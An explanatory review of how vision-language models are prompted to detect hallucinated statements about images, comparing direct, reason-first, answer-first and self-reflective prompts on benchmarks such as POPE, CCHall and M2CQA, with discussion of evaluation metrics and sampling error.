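# Prompting vision-language models to detect hallucinations: direct questions, chain-of-thought and self-reflection

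## The task, the prompts and the measures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned forms and answer questions about charts. Some of the statements a VLM makes about an image are contradicted or not supported by the image, and researchers call these hallucinations. One way to detect them is to ask a VLM, possibly the one that wrote the text, whether a statement about the image is true. The model can answer immediately, reason before answering, or review an answer it has already given. Experiments comparing these options have produced opposite results.

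Take an invented photograph. A woman stands behind a market stall. Two green melons and a brass scale are on the stall, and a grey cat is asleep underneath it. A VLM writes this caption:

> A woman stands behind a market stall. Three melons and a laptop are on the stall, and a black cat is asleep on top of it.

The woman and the stall are right. There is no laptop (an object error), the cat is grey (an attribute error), there are two melons (a count error), and the cat is under the stall (a relation error).

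Researchers sort these errors differently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, group counts with objects and give relations a separate "scene" level. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, use eight types. The cat on the stall would probably fall under "location", since their "relation" type covers cases like riding a horse versus standing next to it. Error rates per type are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also use a wider definition of hallucination, which includes conflicts with world knowledge as well as with the image. Some statements can't be checked against any image. If the caption had mentioned the smell of the melons, Saito and colleagues' annotators would have marked that sentence "unknown" and left it out of the scoring.

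### Detecting, avoiding and correcting

Detection means deciding whether a given statement is hallucinated, and the model that decides is the detector. Mitigation means getting a model to write fewer hallucinations, for example by changing how it selects words. Correction means repairing existing text. For the market caption, a detector would return "false", a successful mitigation method would have produced "two melons", and a correction method would change "three" to "two".

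Papers often mix up detecting, avoiding and correcting hallucinations, mostly because they test all three with the same yes/no questions. *SAKED* (2026) proposes a method for avoiding hallucinations during generation and reports an F1 score of 0.8495 on questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?". *RelCheck* (2026) presents a correction method and uses the same kind of question. But answering a yes/no question means judging a statement, which is detection, so a better score doesn't by itself show that the model now writes captions with fewer hallucinations.

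Measuring avoidance requires free text. The usual metric is CHAIR (2018), the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image. It is sensitive to how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) replaced the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image". The share of hallucinated objects in the captions of LLaVA, an early open VLM, rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the captions grew by about 40%. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore reports F1 alongside CHAIR, to distinguish a model that hallucinates less from one that merely describes less.

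The two abilities seem to be related. Li and colleagues compared verdicts with captions for two models from 2023. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, and none appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445, and five appeared in its captions. This is good evidence that verdicts match captions for simple questions about whether an object is present, but it leaves open whether they also match for counts, colours and relations.

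### Four ways to ask

Here are four prompts for the market caption. The model receives the photograph and the caption along with each one.

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is this caption true of the image? Answer only True or False. |
| Answer-first | Is this caption true of the image? Answer True or False, then explain your answer in two or three sentences. |
| Reason-first | Is this caption true of the image? Compare each detail with the image, step by step, and then answer True or False. |
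| Self-reflective | You answered "True" when asked whether this caption is true of the image. Look at the image again and check your answer. Keep it or change it, and finish with True or False. |

The reason-first prompt is what most papers call a chain-of-thought prompt.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning matters because a VLM generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose x is the image and prompt, v is the verdict and r is the reasoning. With an answer-first prompt, the model draws v from P(v | x) and then r from P(r | x, v), whereas with a reason-first prompt it draws r from P(r | x) and then v from P(v | x, r). Reasoning that comes after a verdict therefore cannot have caused it.

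When a prompt asks for an explanation after the answer, the request can shift the verdict, as any rewording can, because it is part of the input. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a justification after the answer encourages models to ground their decisions in the image, but they also write that such reasoning serves mainly to rationalise the answer. The rationalising account fits the order of generation. The grounding account can be right only if the effect comes from the request rather than from the justification itself. Reasoning models complicate this because they write long reasoning before any answer without being prompted to, so the verdict follows reasoning even with a "direct" prompt.

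Papers also differ in what they compare chain-of-thought with. Mousi and colleagues tested direct, answer-first and reason-first prompts separately. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito and colleagues use an answer-first prompt as the standard, in which the detector scores the caption's correctness from 0 to 100 and then explains the score. Their chain-of-thought prompt asks for two or three sentences of explanation before the score. Any gain or loss from "reasoning" in that paper is therefore a difference between two prompts that both ask for an explanation.

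Studies also differ in how they score answers that software can't read. Mousi and colleagues count any output in the wrong format as an error, while Saito and colleagues give it a score of 50. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for running benchmarks, looks for an exact match and can then use a second model to extract the verdict, because many models don't keep to the format even on yes/no questions. A model that gives a long answer without a clean "True" or "False" would lose accuracy under Mousi and colleagues' rule but might lose none under the toolkit's. Prompts that ask for more text probably produce such answers more often.

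### Yes/no questions about objects

The questions in *SAKED* and *RelCheck* come from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators had labelled 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each. Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

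- at random;
- by taking the objects most frequent in the whole collection ("popular");
- by taking those that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph ("adversarial"), such as a computer mouse when the picture has only a keyboard.

Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes".

The test was hard for models at the time. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, fell from 88.7% accuracy on the random version to 74.4% on the adversarial one, and three of the others answered "yes" more than 95% of the time on every version.

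POPE is now mostly of historical interest. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by F1. Many models also got more than 90% right on both kinds of question, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes POPE as a near-ceiling task.

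Even with one-word answers, the score can depend on how the answer is read. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B outputs on the adversarial questions in two ways. F1 was 82.2 when they used the tokens the model produces for "Yes" and "No", and 76.1 when they used two lower-case tokens that the model never produces in that position. Five of the six mitigation papers they surveyed report adversarial gains smaller than this difference, and none of the six states how the answers were read. Those gains may still be real, since both scores in a comparison may have come from the same reading method, but a gain of a point or two on POPE is weak evidence of improvement.

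### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose a detector scores each statement about the market photograph from 0 to 100 and accepts as true every statement that scores at or above a threshold. The threshold sets how much evidence the detector needs to accept a statement. The scores below are invented.

| Statement | In fact | Score | Threshold 60 | Threshold 35 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
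| A woman stands behind a stall. | true | 95 | yes | yes | yes |
| There are two melons. | true | 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| The cat is asleep. | true | 70 | yes | yes | yes |
| There is a brass scale. | true | 40 | no | yes | yes |
| There are three melons. | false | 75 | yes | yes | yes |
| The cat is black. | false | 50 | no | yes | yes |
| The cat is on top of the stall. | false | 30 | no | no | yes |
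| There is a laptop. | false | 20 | no | no | yes |
| **Accuracy** | | | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| **Macro-F1** | | | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It is the same at thresholds of 60 and 35, but the mistakes differ. The stricter detector misses the scale, and the looser one is wrong about the black cat.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the class "true", precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that the detector accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false".

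At a threshold of 0, the detector answers "yes" to everything, so it gets all four true statements right and every false statement wrong. Accuracy on true statements alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector can detect hallucinations. Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question on the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, for a recall of 100%, an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.67%. The F1 is that high only because POPE computes it for the "yes" class alone. Macro-F1 would have been about 33%. Accuracy on false statements alone is just as uninformative, because, as *GeoContext* (2026) points out, a model that always answers "no" gets every false item right. Mousi and colleagues' counterfactual hallucination rate is one attempt to deal with this, since it counts errors on false statements only for images where the model accepted the true one.

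Overall accuracy is also misleading when most statements are true. *HalDec-Bench* has about 87,500 correct sentences and 16,800 incorrect ones, so a detector that accepted everything would be 84% accurate. Macro-F1 helps, but it still changes with the decision threshold. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on VLMs that assess building damage, notes that when a test has many damaged buildings, a model that answers "damaged" more readily can score higher on both accuracy and macro-F1 without getting better at telling damaged buildings from sound ones.

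Discrimination is how well the detector separates true from false statements, regardless of its threshold. AUROC measures it as the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The table's 4 true and 4 false statements form 16 pairs, and the true statement scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 81%. Random scoring would give 50%. The AUROC is the same for all three columns because only the threshold changes between them.

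Saito and colleagues report AUROC, and their results show why it matters who wrote the text. No model wrote the statements in POPE, but VLMs wrote the captions in *HalDec-Bench*, and some of them also served as detectors. Llama-4 (109B), a 2025 model, reached 77% to 79% on captions by LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2 and CogVLM, but only 59.9% on its own. It seems to have particular trouble with its own mistakes, which is a bad sign for asking a model to check itself. Subtler errors in Llama-4's captions could also lower its score, but GPT-5-mini scored 73.0% on the same captions, even though it was only slightly better on average (73.4% against 70.6%).

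AUROC needs scores, and many experiments record only a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, offers a substitute. Let H be the share of true statements the detector accepts and F the share of false statements it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Discrimination is d′, and the threshold is c, with negative values for a detector that leans towards "yes". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives a rough conversion: a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy on balanced data, 1 to 69% and 2 to 84%. The formulas assume that the evidence for true and for false statements follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for a given model.

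Skewed thresholds persisted after the models of 2023. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 86.9% of the portraits. It correctly identified 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but labelled 22.7% of the real ones as AI. Detecting generated portraits is a different task from caption checking, but it has the same structure.

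A prompt can move the threshold by itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models that judged whether a text was AI-written, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In 24 of 72 comparisons the threshold did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. In the other 48 it moved towards "AI". Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. These models saw no images, and stating a percentage is a much cruder intervention than asking for reasoning. Still, when one prompt beats another on accuracy, a shift in the threshold remains a possible explanation until someone reports the errors on true and false statements separately.

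## CCHall: direct, step-by-step and self-reflective prompts in ten languages

While POPE asks about one object in English, *CCHall* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the detector two answers about the same image, one in English and one in another language, and asks which are hallucinated and whether they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested nine VLMs from 2024 with direct, step-by-step and self-reflective prompts. The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 11 points for six models, lowered it for two and made no real difference for one. The team presented the benchmark in July 2025 at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

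### How the benchmark was built

The images come from four existing datasets, with 900 items from each. GQA and AMBER supply questions with short answers. A GQA question might be about what kind of baked good has powdered sugar on it, and AMBER questions call for a list of the objects in the picture. xFlickr&CO and XM3600 supply captions.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote two false answers for each image. It was instructed to replace one or two object nouns in the correct answer with similar objects that the image doesn't contain. In the prompt's example, "Plumbing part lying on a wooden table" becomes a camera on a wooden table in one false answer and a robot in the other. CCHall therefore tests for object errors, not for wrong colours or counts like the black cat and the three melons in the market caption. Its false answers were written deliberately, whereas those in *HalDec-Bench*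 came from VLMs trying to describe the image correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then used Google Translate to put the answers into nine languages, which they grouped by how much text and data exist for each:

- Croatian, Welsh and Swahili (low-resource);
- Czech, Dutch and Swedish (medium-resource);
- French, Spanish and Portuguese (high-resource).

Each item pairs an English answer with an answer in one of these languages, chosen at random. Three reviewers checked every item by translating it back into English and scoring it from 0 to 100. The average score was 87.1, and the team redid the 11 items that scored below 80.

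Translating back into English doesn't catch every mistake. In one AMBER item, the English list of objects in an outdoor scene includes "leave", meaning foliage. The Welsh list has "gadael", the verb "to leave", which translates back to "leave", so the check misses the mistake. A Swahili caption for a close-up photograph has "risasi", a bullet, where it should have a word for a photographic shot. Both mistakes are among the four error cases that the paper prints, so the Welsh and Swahili items probably contain more.

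### One photograph, four labels

The market photograph has a cat asleep under the stall. Suppose the correct caption is "A cat sleeps under a market stall", the two false versions have a dog and a rabbit, and the other language is French. The detector has to choose one of four labels:

| English answer | French answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A cat sleeps under a market stall. | Un **chat** (cat) dort sous un étal de marché. | Non-hallucination |
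| A cat sleeps under a market stall. | Un **chien** (dog) dort sous un étal de marché. | Cross-lingual, non-cross-modal |
| A dog sleeps under a market stall. | Un **chien** (dog) dort sous un étal de marché. | Cross-modal, non-cross-lingual |
| A dog sleeps under a market stall. | Un **lapin** (rabbit) dort sous un étal de marché. | Cross-modal, cross-lingual |

The label names are confusing. In practice, "cross-modal" means that the English answer is false, and "cross-lingual" means that the two answers differ in meaning. If the English answer correctly mentions a cat and the French answer mentions a dog, the label is therefore "non-cross-modal", even though the French answer contradicts the image. No label covers a false English answer with a true French one.

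The label depends on two yes/no judgments: whether the English answer is true of the image, and whether the two answers mean the same thing. Guessing both would score 25% on average (½ × ½). A detector that read both languages perfectly but never saw the image would only have to guess the first, and would average 50%. With a direct prompt, only GPT-4o scored above 50%.

This also makes CCHall scores lower than POPE scores for the same ability. If a detector makes one judgment correctly with probability a and the other with probability b, and its mistakes are independent, its accuracy is a × b. If both judgments are equally accurate, GPT-4o's 67.1% with a direct prompt would correspond to about 82% on each, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 44.5% to about 67%. These figures are only illustrations, because the paper doesn't score the two judgments separately.

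Comparing the languages may have been a large part of the difficulty. Averaged over five models, F1 was 65.9 when both answers were true and 46.2 when both contained the same error. It was lower for the two labels where the answers differ in meaning, at 38.7 when only the non-English answer was false and 35.3 when the answers contained different errors. F1 also depends on how readily a model picks each label, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

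Zhang and colleagues also ran three sizes of InternVL2, an open VLM, without the images. The score of the 8B model (eight billion parameters) fell from 34.0% to 26.5%, the 4B model's from 27.7% to 23.7%, and the 2B model's from 25.3% to 21.1%. The 8B model clearly used the images, but without them a competent reader of both languages would still have scored around 50%, far above all three models.

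### The three prompts

The step-by-step prompt tells the model that it is a hallucination detection system and defines the four labels. It then gives the image, the question, the two answers and the options, and adds "Let's think step by step!" The model must write out its reasoning and finish with a letter and the name of a label. The paper prints this prompt in full but not the direct or self-reflective one, so readers can't check whether the three differ in anything besides the reasoning they ask for.

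The self-reflective prompt, SRO (Self-Reflection-Only), comes from *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2024). The model answers, generates questions about details such as the object's colour or position, and then reconsiders its answer. Lin and colleagues found that SRO raised POPE scores by 0.6 to 1.1 points for Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4o.

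Here is the average accuracy on CCHall's four datasets, in percent, with the change from the direct prompt in brackets:

| Model (all 2024) | Direct | Reason-first | Self-reflective (SRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 74.8 (+7.7) | 70.4 (+3.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.5 | 54.9 (+10.4) | 53.6 (+9.1) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.1 | 42.3 (+4.2) | 42.4 (+4.3) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 35.6 | 39.1 (+3.5) | 39.2 (+3.6) |
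| Pixtral-12B | 35.0 | 46.3 (+11.3) | 46.6 (+11.6) |
| InternVL2-8B | 34.0 | 36.7 (+2.7) | 35.1 (+1.1) |
| InternVL2-4B | 27.7 | 15.5 (−12.2) | 11.0 (−16.7) |
| InternVL2-2B | 25.3 | 21.7 (−3.6) | 8.9 (−16.4) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.9 | 25.2 (+0.3) | 24.5 (−0.4) |

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but it's possible to estimate them. According to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is

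SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side. For the difference between two prompts on the same questions, the standard error is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, question by question. Two prompts to the same model usually fail on many of the same questions, so r should be positive. The paper reports only totals, which leaves r unknown. Setting it to 0 is the cautious choice, and 0.5 is a plausible value. At an accuracy of 50%, where the error is largest, the intervals in percentage points are:

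| | One dataset (900 items) | All four (3,600 items) |
|---|---|---|
| A single accuracy | ±3.3 | ±1.6 |
| A difference, r = 0 | ±4.6 | ±2.3 |
| A difference, r = 0.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.6 |

Even with r at 0, the change from the direct prompt to the reason-first prompt is larger than sampling error for eight of the nine models, all but Qwen2-VL-2B. InternVL2-8B's gain of 2.7 points only just exceeds sampling error, and about one of the table's 18 comparisons with the direct prompt would do so by chance if prompts made no difference.

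SRO's gain on InternVL2-8B is within the error. I also see little sign that SRO beats the reason-first prompt on any model. With SRO, GPT-4o scored 4.4 points lower, which is well outside the error, and Gemini scored 1.3 points lower, which is within it. Pixtral scored 0.3 points higher with SRO, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Only large differences are meaningful on single datasets. Reasoning first raised GPT-4o's score by 11.0 points on AMBER, 10.8 on GQA and 8.9 on xFlickr&CO, but by 0.2 on XM3600, where it already scored 82.9% with the direct prompt. It helped about as much on GQA, where answers are often a single word, as on AMBER, where the model can go through long lists object by object. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained between 7.2 and 16.2 points on each of the four datasets.

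These intervals cover the choice of questions and the randomness in a model's output on a single run, but not changes in the prompt's wording. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, warns that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Zhang and colleagues left each model's randomness settings at their defaults and report no repeat runs, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

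### Do simple prompts suit weaker models?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that basic methods, meaning reason-first prompts and SRO, are more suitable for models with fewer than 12 billion parameters, while stronger models do better with more advanced methods. As a ranking of methods within each model, this holds for the six models in their main table. InternVL2-8B, Llama and Qwen2-VL-7B did best with a basic method. Of the methods in that table, HalluciMAD, a debate between copies of a model, worked best for Pixtral, Gemini and GPT-4o, at 51.8%, 59.1% and 77.5%. (VDGD, which adds an image description, reached 69.1% on GPT-4o. In a separate test on Gemini, UniHD, which adds outside tools, beat HalluciMAD with 61.8%.)

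The reason-first prompt brought the largest gains on Pixtral, Gemini and GPT-4o, the three models that the paper counts as powerful, so the claim should not be read to mean that weaker models gain more from reasoning. GPT-4o had the least room to improve, and the prompt removed 23% of its errors, compared with 19% for Gemini, 17% for Pixtral and 4% to 7% for the three mid-sized models. The best test of the claim would be the three models with 2 or 4 billion parameters, but the paper gives their results for each prompting method only in the appendix. Two of them did worse with both basic methods, and the third was guessing whatever the prompt.

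Pixtral's gain on AMBER is hard to interpret. Its direct score there was 23.9%, slightly below chance, and it gained 16.8 points, compared with 7.9 on GQA and 5.4 on xFlickr&CO. Some of the AMBER gain may come from Pixtral giving more answers in the required format rather than from better judgment.

### Scores far below chance

A model that guesses on 3,600 items will nearly always score between 23.6% and 26.4%. InternVL2-2B and Qwen2-VL-2B fall in that range with the direct prompt, so they show no sign that they can do the task. InternVL2-2B still fell to 21.7% with the reason-first prompt and to 8.9% with SRO, even though reasoning can't make a guesser worse at telling true answers from false ones. InternVL2-4B started slightly above chance and fell to 11.0%.

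The most likely explanation is that many of their answers didn't match any option. The software extracts the final answer by looking for a fixed pattern, which a small model may not produce after writing several paragraphs. If at least a quarter of InternVL2-4B's extractable answers under SRO were right, then at most 44% of its answers were extractable. Lin and colleagues had a related problem with the debate method that SRO derives from. Most open models couldn't take part, and some didn't understand the prompts.

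Zhang and colleagues don't discuss unreadable answers or say how they scored them. A model could also score below chance by systematically confusing the labels. GPT-4o confused them in one of the printed error cases, where the English and Portuguese captions both put a horse in a picture of an adult and a child. It correctly wrote that there was no horse and that both captions made the same mistake, but then wrongly chose "cross-modal, cross-lingual" because the mistake was in both languages. This would have to happen on a great many items to explain a score of 11%, and it doesn't explain why the score was 27.7% without reasoning.

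A verdict that software can't read is still a failure for someone who wants to use InternVL2-4B as a detector, but these scores are almost useless as evidence about whether reasoning harms a model's judgment.

The other printed errors involve language. GPT-4o translated the Welsh word "delw" (a statue or image) as "person" and so missed a false object. It treated the French "beignets" as a different pastry from the English "donuts", although they are the same according to the label. It also read the Swahili word for desert as "savanna". Writing out a translation can help the model compare the answers properly, but a mistake in the translation carries over into the verdict.

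Longer responses also had more errors, particularly those above 120 words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the answer leads models to generate extra steps. If so, hard items cause both the length and the errors, and the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning is harmful.

### Problems in the published figures

The reported average of 8.9% for InternVL2-2B with SRO doesn't match the four scores it should be based on (9.7, 10.3, 4.3 and 28.1), whose mean is 13.1. The 28.1, for XM3600, may be a copying error, because it is identical to the model's score on that dataset with the direct prompt. An average of 8.9 would require an XM3600 score of about 11.3, but the model is far below chance with either average.

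Llama's reason-first and SRO results are almost the same on every dataset: 32.0 and 32.1, 34.3 and 34.4, 43.6 and 43.7, 46.4 and 46.4. A difference of 0.1 points is one item out of 900, and Qwen2-VL-7B's results under the two prompts always differ by about two items or fewer. If switching prompts changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the items, the totals would typically differ by about 13 items, so matches this close across eight comparisons are very unlikely in separate runs. Perhaps SRO started from the reason-first answer and the models almost never changed it, but the paper doesn't mention the coincidence. It's safest not to treat SRO as a separate success for these two models.

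The macro-F1 figures are in worse shape:

- For SRO, Qwen2-VL-2B has exactly the same four values as the 7B model (43.5, 34.8, 52.3 and 52.4), although their average accuracies are 24.5% and 42.4%.
- InternVL2-4B's macro-F1 hardly moves between the direct prompt and SRO (36.7 and 36.6), while its accuracy falls from 27.7% to 11.0%.
- Random guessing has a macro-F1 of 29.9.

None of these is possible with the usual macro-F1 formula and evenly distributed labels, which the paper says it aimed for. With equal numbers of each label, accuracy equals average recall. A label with recall R has an F1 of at most 2R/(1 + R), which requires perfect precision. An accuracy of 11.0% therefore limits macro-F1 to about 20, and 24.5% limits it to about 39, but Qwen2-VL-2B's reported average is 45.7.

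Random guessing has a precision on each label equal to that label's share of the items, and a recall equal to that label's share of the guesses. F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall. The mean of that average across four labels is 25%, so 29.9 is too high for random guessing.

If the team calculated macro-F1 only on readable answers, that would explain part of this, but not the random baseline, where every guess is readable, or the repeated Qwen values, which look copied. It would also mean that InternVL2-4B's readable answers were about as good with SRO as without it, which fits the idea that its collapse was a formatting problem. The accuracy column is more reliable. The errors found so far don't affect the accuracies of GPT-4o, Gemini and Pixtral, which the main result depends on.

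Some of the gain from reasoning may also come from a lower threshold for calling an answer false. Three of the four labels involve at least one false answer, so a model that calls more answers false could score higher. The paper doesn't report errors on true and false answers separately for each prompt.

### Results by language

Zhang and colleagues show that five models were most accurate when the second answer was in a high-resource language and least accurate when it was in a low-resource one, but they don't say which prompt they used. They attribute the difference to a shortage of training data in languages like Welsh. Bad translations may also be a cause, since "gadael" and "risasi" would confuse a fluent reader too.

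Other research does support a real difference between languages. *VEPO* (Fu, Feng et al., 2026) reports that VLMs hallucinate objects more in low-resource languages, where the connection between image and text is weaker and models rely more on which words usually appear together. Its training method reduced hallucinations on Chinese, French and Hindi versions of POPE, most of all in Hindi, the lowest-resource of the three.

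Low-resource languages may impair hallucination detection less than they impair question answering. The 2026 study *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested factual questions without images in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Answer accuracy fell sharply in the low-resource languages, but performance at detecting false answers often fell much less. However, the best detectors in that study used the model's internal states, whereas a prompted detector like those in CCHall depends on the model's ability to interpret the Welsh or Swahili text.

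CCHall doesn't show whether reasoning helps more in some languages than in others, because it doesn't break down the prompt gains by language. Even with that breakdown, it would be hard to tell, because 3,600 items are split across nine languages, or about 400 each. A difference between two prompts in one language would need to exceed roughly 7 points with r at 0, or 5 with r at 0.5. Pixtral and Gemini gained enough overall to make such a comparison worthwhile, but Llama and Qwen2-VL-7B didn't.

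The closest experiment to a test of prompt language used bilingual context with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt with English context to one that added what they call the source language, apparently the language of the second answer. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on AMBER (49.2% to 51.4%), 4.8 on GQA (53.2% to 58.0%), 2.3 on xFlickr&CO and 0.2 on XM3600. The English-only scores are the same as Gemini's reason-first scores, so any benefit is in addition to that of reasoning. Only the GQA gain exceeds the cautious limit of 4.6 points for a single dataset. The average gain of 2.4 points barely exceeds the limit for all four datasets together. Bilingual context probably helps Gemini a little, and nobody seems to have tried it on the other eight models.

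There don't seem to be any published CCHall results for newer models either. Small models have improved on other tests. According to *InternVL3.5* (2025), its 2B model gained 2.6 points over its predecessor on the combined score for three hallucination benchmarks, including POPE. Those benchmarks don't compare prompts, so it is still unknown whether a newer 2B model could finish an SRO exchange with an answer that software can read.

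## M2CQA: answering before or after reasoning, in English and Arabic

Mousi and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute published the M2CQA (Multimodal MENA Contrastive Question Answering) benchmark in February 2026. They report accuracy on true and false statements separately for each prompt. This helps show whether reasoning makes a detector better at telling true answers from false ones or just more likely to call an answer false, which CCHall's published scores can't show. M2CQA also includes an answer-first prompt, which CCHall lacks.

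In Mousi and colleagues' tests, asking for a justification mostly made the models stricter. Reasoning before answering badly lowered the scores of two models, barely changed a third's and, on the paper's own metric, improved the fourth's. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that models hallucinate less when they answer before giving reasons, and more when they reason first.

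### Building the benchmark

M2CQA has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two false ones. The team collected the images through country-specific Google searches on subjects such as food, clothing, markets and religious buildings. For one image, the true statement is that the weapon is a traditional khanjar, a curved dagger. The false ones are that it is a ceremonial sword for traditional dances and that it is a hunting knife for outdoor survival. The detector judges one statement at a time.

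Rejecting these false statements requires cultural knowledge as well as visual recognition. A detector that lacks knowledge of the khanjar may recognize a dagger in the image and still accept the statement that it is a hunting knife. In POPE, the detector only has to recognize that a common object is missing.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote a multiple-choice question with three options for each image. To remove questions that a model can answer from the wording alone, the team had GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each one without the image, and discarded it only if both were right. GPT-4.1 then turned the options into statements. An in-house system translated the questions into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and GPT-4.1 translated them into two spoken varieties, Egyptian and Levantine.

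The three prompts all open with a request to decide whether a statement is true or false:

| Prompt | What it adds | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | The verdict |
| Answer-first | "and then provide a justification" | The verdict, then "Evidence:" and an explanation |
| Reason-first | "Please think about the statement and provide your thinking steps" | "Thinking Steps:" and the reasoning, then the verdict |

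Mousi and colleagues print the prompts in every language variety, so readers can confirm that little besides the language differs between them. In the dialect versions, only the statement is in dialect, and the instructions stay in Standard Arabic. Under those instructions, the model should use the Standard Arabic word for "false" (*khata'*), but the correct answers printed beside the dialect examples use a colloquial word (*ghalat*). Software that accepted only one of these words would mark some correct rejections as errors.

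### The counterfactual hallucination rate

The paper's main metric is the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR). It takes the images whose true statement the model accepts and gives the share where the model also accepts at least one false alternative:

CFHR = (A − B) / A,

where A is the share of images whose true statement the model accepts, and B is the share where it accepts the true statement and rejects both false ones. If a detector accepts both the khanjar and the hunting knife, the image counts as a hallucination. If it rejects the khanjar, the image drops out of the calculation, whatever the detector decides about the sword and the knife.

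AIN, an Arabic-focused model, accepted 0.95 of the true statements in Standard Arabic with the direct prompt, and its CFHR was 0.55. It therefore got 0.95 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.43 of the images fully right. On another 0.52 of the images it accepted the true statement and at least one false one, and on the remaining 0.05 it rejected the true statement.

A detector that flipped a coin for every statement would have a CFHR of 0.75, because it would reject both false statements only a quarter of the time. A detector that rejects nearly everything can have a very low CFHR, so Mousi and colleagues warn against reading the rate in isolation. The rate also rises with the number of false statements per image, although they found that comparisons between models and prompts were much the same with only one false statement per image.

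CFHR adds less to plain accuracy than its definition suggests. If a detector's verdicts on the three statements were independent, CFHR would equal 1 − s², where s is the share of false statements it rejects. For Gemma-3-27B in Standard Arabic with the direct prompt, s is 0.81, so the formula gives 0.34, compared with a published rate of 0.30. Across all 36 combinations of model, language and prompt in the main results, the published rate is within 0.09 of the formula's value, and usually within 0.05. Accuracy on false statements therefore gives nearly the same information as CFHR. Mousi and colleagues present CFHR as revealing failures that standard metrics hide, and an average over true and false statements can indeed hide them.

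### Results for four models

The main comparison covers four models from 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemma-3-27B are general-purpose. AIN and Fanar-Oryx are Qwen-based models with further training on Arabic language and culture. Several of M2CQA's authors also worked on Fanar.

Each cell gives the share of true statements accepted, the share of false statements rejected, and the CFHR. The dialect figures are averages of the Egyptian and Levantine results.

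| Language | Model | Direct | Answer-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.93 / 0.94 / **0.10** | 0.91 / 0.95 / **0.08** | 0.93 / 0.93 / **0.12** |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 / 0.88 / **0.19** | 0.92 / 0.89 / **0.18** | 0.92 / 0.90 / **0.16** |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 0.94 / 0.93 / **0.12** | 0.94 / 0.93 / **0.12** | 0.91 / 0.92 / **0.13** |
| | AIN | 0.93 / 0.91 / **0.14** | 0.88 / 0.93 / **0.11** | 0.85 / 0.84 / **0.25** |
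| Standard Arabic | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.88 / 0.91 / **0.14** | 0.85 / 0.93 / **0.11** | 0.86 / 0.91 / **0.15** |
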